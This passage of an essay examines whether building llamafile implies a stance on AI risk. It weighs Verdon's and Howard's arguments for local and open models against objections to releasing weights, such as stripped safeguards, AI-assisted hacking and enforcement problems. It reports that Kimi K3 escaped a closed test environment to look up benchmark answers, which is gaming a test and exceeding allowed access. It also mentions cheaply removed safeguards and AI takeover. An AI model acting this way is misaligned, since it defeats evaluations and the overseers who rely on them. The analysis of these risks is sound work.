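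The difference matters because not every organization hosts its own models. Wiz puts the share that do at 75 percent in its summary of its findings, *The State of AI in the Cloud 2025* (2025), which doesn't mention llamafile. If the 32 percent refers only to that group, it amounts to about 24 percent of all the organizations Wiz studied.

Wiz's *Key Takeaways from the 2025 State of AI in the Cloud Report* (2025) draws on data from more than 150,000 cloud accounts, so it leaves out businesses that don't use the cloud. As *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) explains in more detail, Wiz looks for signs of AI software in the cloud systems it examines. Wiz warns that the results are minimum estimates for those systems and don't measure adoption worldwide. Finding a program doesn't show how often anyone runs it, or that anyone chose it. Among organizations that host their own models, 68 percent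 got at least some of those models inside other companies' software.

Wiz's figure is still good evidence that llamafile spread well beyond hobbyists. But we can learn very little from it about how many people run llamafile on their own computers, because Wiz counted software on rented servers.

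## Does building local AI make someone an accelerationist or a skeptic about AI risk?

Someone who knows Tunney only through llamafile might conclude that she doubts AI is dangerous, since a person who expected a catastrophe wouldn't help people run AI where no company or government can supervise it. They might also infer that she wants faster progress, since her software brings AI to more people sooner.

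People do build things they consider dangerous. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, notes that many were surprised to hear the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of extinction while developing AI themselves. The leaders explained that nobody can understand the risks without access to the best models.

Local AI also has everyday uses. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes researchers who used local models to remove patients' identities from radiology reports, and lawyers who worry that a cloud service will record confidential conversations. Other users want to avoid price rises or overcautious refusals. A programmer could work on local AI for any of these reasons without having an opinion on humanity's long-term future.

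Building local AI is still some evidence of sympathy with e/acc, because the movement's founder promotes local AI. Suppose that one programmer in five sympathizes with e/acc, and that sympathizers are twice as likely as others to work on local AI. A third of local AI developers would then be sympathizers. These numbers are invented, but they show that even if the connection is real, assuming that a local AI developer sympathizes with e/acc could be wrong most of the time.

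### Verdon's "Second Amendment for AI"

Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, an interview from December 2024, discusses whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the American right to own guns. The magazine's introduction describes Verdon's company, Extropic, as trying both to make artificial general intelligence arrive quickly and to keep it beyond the control of any single corporation or government.

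Verdon explains his reasoning in The Atlas Society's *Objectively Speaking with Gill Verdon Transcript* (2025). He argues that if only the government and a few allied companies may have AI, people who seek power will use it to establish a tyranny. He thinks privately owned guns deter tyrants by denying the state a complete monopoly on violence, but that control now depends less on violence than on predicting and steering people's behavior. Whoever runs a central AI service could tilt its users' thinking in "almost untraceable" ways. He concludes that people need AI systems they own and control themselves, to strengthen their own skepticism.

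Running a model locally provides some of this protection, since the developer can't read the conversations or quietly change the model later, but it doesn't remove a bias that the developer trained into the weights. The comparison with guns is also weak, because armed citizens can make a country hard to govern even if the army has better weapons, while a laptop model may do little to protect its owner from persuasion by a far more capable one. Verdon's answer, and Extropic's business, is to make chips so efficient that individuals can afford enough AI.

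Faster progress might even work against individual ownership of AI. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that AI becomes more capable by using ever more computing power, data and electricity. AI systems are therefore moving into larger data centers, whereas computers in the 1970s were getting smaller and spreading out. Someone who cares mainly about individual ownership might want the leading companies to slow down until ordinary hardware catches up.

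Verdon dismisses "AI doomerism", but he assumes in his own argument that AI could be powerful enough to support a tyranny. He doubts that the people who want to restrict it would make anyone safer.

### Howard's argument about concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, recommends open models for reasons that don't depend on e/acc. His essay responds to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licenses for their developers. He thinks such rules would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI's abilities level off, but he focuses on the case where AI becomes the most powerful technology in history.

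Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never help someone do harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee has to deny the public the model itself and allow only a restricted service. The developer's staff would still have the full model and could use it to build the next one faster than anyone outside. Governments, rivals and criminals would want it too. Some would train their own, which Howard thought might cost about $100 million in 2023, and others would steal the weights or bribe someone to copy them. The public would then face several powerful groups without comparable tools.

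Howard wants governments to regulate how people use AI instead of how developers train it. He supports strict rules for high-risk uses such as medicine, and would require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He recommends patience and wide consultation, and nowhere argues that companies should develop AI faster.

Parts of his case have aged badly. He says "we have time", and cites an estimate that transformative general AI had less than a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2043. Given the progress since then, that looks far too low. He also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because models do harm only when someone uses them. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Testing is a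 kind of use, but rules that cover only finished products would not apply to it.

His worry about concentrated power still holds despite these problems, and people who take AI's dangers seriously share it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that keeping powerful systems away from bad actors is critical, but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work on the most advanced AI.

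### The case against releasing weights

The main safety objection to open-weight models is that nobody can take them back. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block abusers and replace the model if it finds a fault. It can't do any of this with copies people have downloaded. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, mentions that Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can try to train this behavior out of later versions, but that won't change the copies people already have.

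Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can train a model further until it complies. Sokhansanj cites researchers who removed nearly all the safeguards from a large open model for less than $200, without much loss of ability.

Local AI makes enforcement harder still. Sokhansanj argues that existing rules were written for models run by an identifiable organization that controls who uses them and can monitor what they produce. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. But a developer can use a large model's output to give some of its ability to a small model that runs on a personal computer. License terms that forbid harmful uses don't help much either, because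 companies usually enforce them by cutting off a customer's access, which they can't do once the model is on the customer's computer. To find out what people do with local models, authorities would have to monitor personal computers, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of people's rights.

Howard responds to the danger of misuse by arguing that most people aren't malicious, so if everyone has access to powerful models, many more people will use them to find and fix weaknesses than to exploit them. This argument is less convincing if the danger comes from a system with harmful aims of its own. More copies mean more chances for someone to run one carelessly, and well-meaning users could be as careless as anyone. A defender of open models could respond that having many independent AI systems would make it harder for any one of them to take over. That depends on whether the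 others would detect the attempt in time and be strong enough to stop it.

### Cyberattacks with open models

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers use programs that let an AI model search for weaknesses and exploit them with little human help. Security professionals developed these programs to test defenses. The attackers combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, a person gave the AI only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

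The attacks confirm that people will misuse capable models that anyone can download, but they don't show how much of the harm depends on open weights. Neither Johnson nor Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says what share of the attacks used open models rather than resold access, and some attackers who used open models could presumably have bought access to a commercial one. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses was new and that standard precautions would prevent nearly everything it had seen. So far, AI has made familiar crimes faster and cheaper, and the harm falls far short of a catastrophe.

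Open models seem to appeal to criminals more because they are cheap and compliant than because they are the best. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes found Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking tasks. But it didn't refuse the tasks, and its safeguards didn't block them.

The attacks also test Howard's hope that defenders would benefit from open models. In September, Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little when an automated attempt fails, while a hospital that lets AI change its systems could shut down its own services. Johnson mentions outages that seem to result partly from the rush to fix flaws AI had found. Defenders may fare better once organizations fix their oldest weaknesses. Rob Joyce, a former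 cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears the brush.

Defenders can also pay for commercial models legally, so they may need open ones less than criminals do. Open models are still useful to defenders who can't afford commercial ones or don't want to send confidential code to another company.

### Limiting a model before release

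Developers can try to make a model less dangerous before they publish its weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. Constantin reports the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
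| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Finding flaws in programs takes many of the same skills as writing programs, and Moonshot wanted its model to be good at programming. An attacker could also use DeepSeek's model, or train Moonshot's on some of the missing material. Filtering might work better for dangers that depend on rare specialist knowledge, which a model is less likely to pick up from ordinary programming.

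A developer can also delay releasing the weights to leave time for testing. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives July 16 as K3's release date and July 27 as the deadline for publishing its weights. A gap like this gives outsiders a chance to find problems before the weights are published, but it helps only if the company is willing to change its plans.

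### How much of this applies to llamafile

Moonshot and Meta decide whether to release the models they train, while Tunney wrote llamafile, which runs models that other people have already released. Without llamafile, people could still have downloaded the same weights, run them with llama.cpp, and removed a model's safeguards. Neither Johnson nor Martin mentions llamafile in connection with the attacks.

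The objection still partly applies to her work. Llamafile makes local models easier to use, and her faster code also went into llama.cpp, so she has probably increased the number of people who can run unmonitored models. The privacy that Mozilla promised llamafile's users would protect criminals as well as doctors. Distributing a llamafile that contains a model's weights also puts more copies of the model in circulation. Tunney has said she wants old models to remain usable for a long time, but a developer who discovered that a model was dangerous would want the opposite.

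Her software matters less for the most capable open models, because they are too big for ordinary computers. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights. Even compressed as heavily as Ternary Bonsai's, they would take up about 600 gigabytes, too much for Tunney's own 512-gigabyte machine. People generally run such models on servers, where the company that owns the hardware may be able to cut off their access. But smaller models are improving too, and it matters more who can run them as they get closer to the best commercial ones. Sokhansanj estimated in 2025 that local models were only a few months behind.

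Sokhansanj suggests that programs for running local models should include optional safety features. For example, a parent could limit what a model discusses with a child, and the program could check whether someone had tampered with the weights. The developers of llamafile could add such features without giving up local AI. The features would protect people who wanted protection, but anyone planning to do harm could turn them off.

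Programmers may also disagree about how responsible they are for what others do with their work. Sokhansanj cites a study of contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and videos of real people. The contributors tended to think that the technology was inevitable and that they were only making tools. Someone with this attitude could build software for local AI while believing that AI is very dangerous. Attributing this attitude to Tunney would be a guess.

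A programmer's support for local AI can also depend on how capable the model is. Someone who helped people run LLaMA on their laptops in 2023 because it seemed too weak to do much harm could still want companies to keep the weights of a far more capable model private.
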